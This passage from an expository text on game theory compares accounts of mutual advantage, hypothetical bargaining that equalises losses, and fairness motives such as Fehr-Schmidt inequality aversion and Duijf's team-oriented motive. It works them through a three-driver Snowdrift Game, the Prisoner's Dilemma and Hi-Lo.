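Karpus and Radzvilas's measure also depends on each player's best possible payoff, even if the others would never agree to the outcome that gives it. Suppose C has a bet that pays her 6 if A ends up digging alone. Her best payoff rises from 4 to 10. When all three dig, she now gets only 20% of her possible gain, so the score falls to 20. The score when only A and B dig is still 25, so the measure now selects that outcome and C free-rides. Her bet causes this even though the measure excludes the outcome she bet on.

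The same sensitivity affects the Prisoner's Dilemma in which Row gets 5 by defecting alone. Here Karpus and Radzvilas's measure selects mutual cooperation only if the players cannot randomise, although they say it does so in every version they discuss. At (cooperate, cooperate), Row gets a quarter of his possible gain and Column gets half of hers. If Row instead defects one time in seven while Column always cooperates, each gets 36% of their possible gain, which is a higher score.

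As a remedy, they suggest leaving out every outcome that is not rationalizable. This would remove C's bet, because A would never dig alone. But it would also remove all digging, leaving the Snowdrift Game with no mutually advantageous outcome.

### Imagined bargains

In hypothetical bargaining, a theory due to the psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater, people who cannot talk to each other work out what they would agree to if they could, and then do their part. Misyak and Chater used Nash's solution to predict the agreement. Radzvilas objects that it is insensitive to how else the players might divide the gains, and proposes choosing the agreement that makes their losses most nearly equal. A player's loss is the part of her possible gain that she gives up. He uses a game in which the players get nothing unless they choose matching options:

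| Agreement | Payoffs | Row's loss | Column's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100, 98 | 0% | 2% |
| Second | 2, 99 | 98% | 1% |
| Third | 1, 100 | 99% | 0% |

The second agreement is a compromise in that it is each player's second choice, but losses are most nearly equal under the first.

Some experimental evidence favours equalising losses. Faillo and colleagues asked pairs of people to choose the same slice of a pie without communicating. In one game the slices were worth (9, 10), (10, 9) and (9, 9). Karpus and Radzvilas's measure scores all three at 90, but 74% of people chose (9, 9), where the losses are equal. By Radzvilas's count, equalising losses was a good predictor in 10 of the 11 games and the measure of mutual advantage in 9. The difference is small, and people may have chosen (9, 9) simply because it was the odd one out and so the easiest to agree on.

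Radzvilas's rule is seriously limited as a definition of mutual advantage because it allows only agreements that nobody would gain by breaking, so the drivers' only possible agreement is to wait. He accepts that real people may be less strict, and cites an experiment by Misyak and Chater in which most pairs avoided the only equilibrium.

Even if the drivers could agree to dig, one of his two ways of extending the rule to larger groups would not rule out C's free ride. It ranks one outcome above another only if the losses of every pair of players are closer together. A and B have equal losses both when all three dig and when C free rides, so this method cannot rank the two outcomes. His other method measures how far each player's share is from an equal part of the total. When all dig, each driver has a third. When C free rides, A and B have a sixth each and C has two thirds, so this method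 ranks digging together first.

### Fairness as a motive

Another approach is to treat fairness as something the players want. *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* (Duijf, 2021) examines theories that adjust material payoffs for such motives. In the best-known one, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a player loses satisfaction at a rate *α* for being behind others and *β* for being ahead, averaged over the other players. The rate *β* is less than 1 and no greater than *α*.

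If A and B dig while C waits, C is 3 ahead of each of them, so her satisfaction is 4 − 3*β*. Digging would give her 2, so she prefers to dig if *β* is above 2/3. If this is true of all three drivers, digging together is a Nash equilibrium. But everyone waiting is an equilibrium too, because a driver who dug alone would get −2 and also fall 6 behind each of the others. The drivers' dislike of inequality makes the Snowdrift Game something like Hi-Lo, with a good equilibrium and a bad one.

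Duijf shows that inequality aversion, altruism and reciprocity cannot rule out the bad equilibrium (low, low) in Hi-Lo. The players' payoffs are always equal, so inequality aversion makes no difference. Giving weight to the other player's payoff does not help either, because if Row plays low, Column does best for both of them by playing low. Rabin's reciprocity also fails, since at (low, low) each player is already giving the other as much as she can, given what the other plays, so neither has any unkindness to punish.

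Duijf then constructs a motive that does work, in which each player cares about her own payoff, with weight *γ*, and about the best the team could achieve given her choice, with weight *δ*. At (low, low) in Hi-Lo, a player's total is *γ* + *δ*. If she switched to high, she would lose her own payoff of 1, but the best the team could achieve would rise to 2, at (high, high), so her total would be 2*δ*. She switches if *δ* is greater than *γ*. Duijf concludes that individual motives can produce the same choices as team reasoning, but leaves open whether people can work out what the team values without reasoning as a team.

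In the snowdrift, whether a driver digs can depend on what the team values. If the team values the smallest payoff, in the spirit of Karpus and Radzvilas, the best it can achieve is 2 if she digs and 1 if she waits. Waiting never raises her own payoff by more than 3, so she digs whatever the others do if *δ* is more than three times *γ*. If the team values the total payoff, it can reach 6 whether or not she digs, as long as somebody else does, so the team motive gives her no reason to dig.
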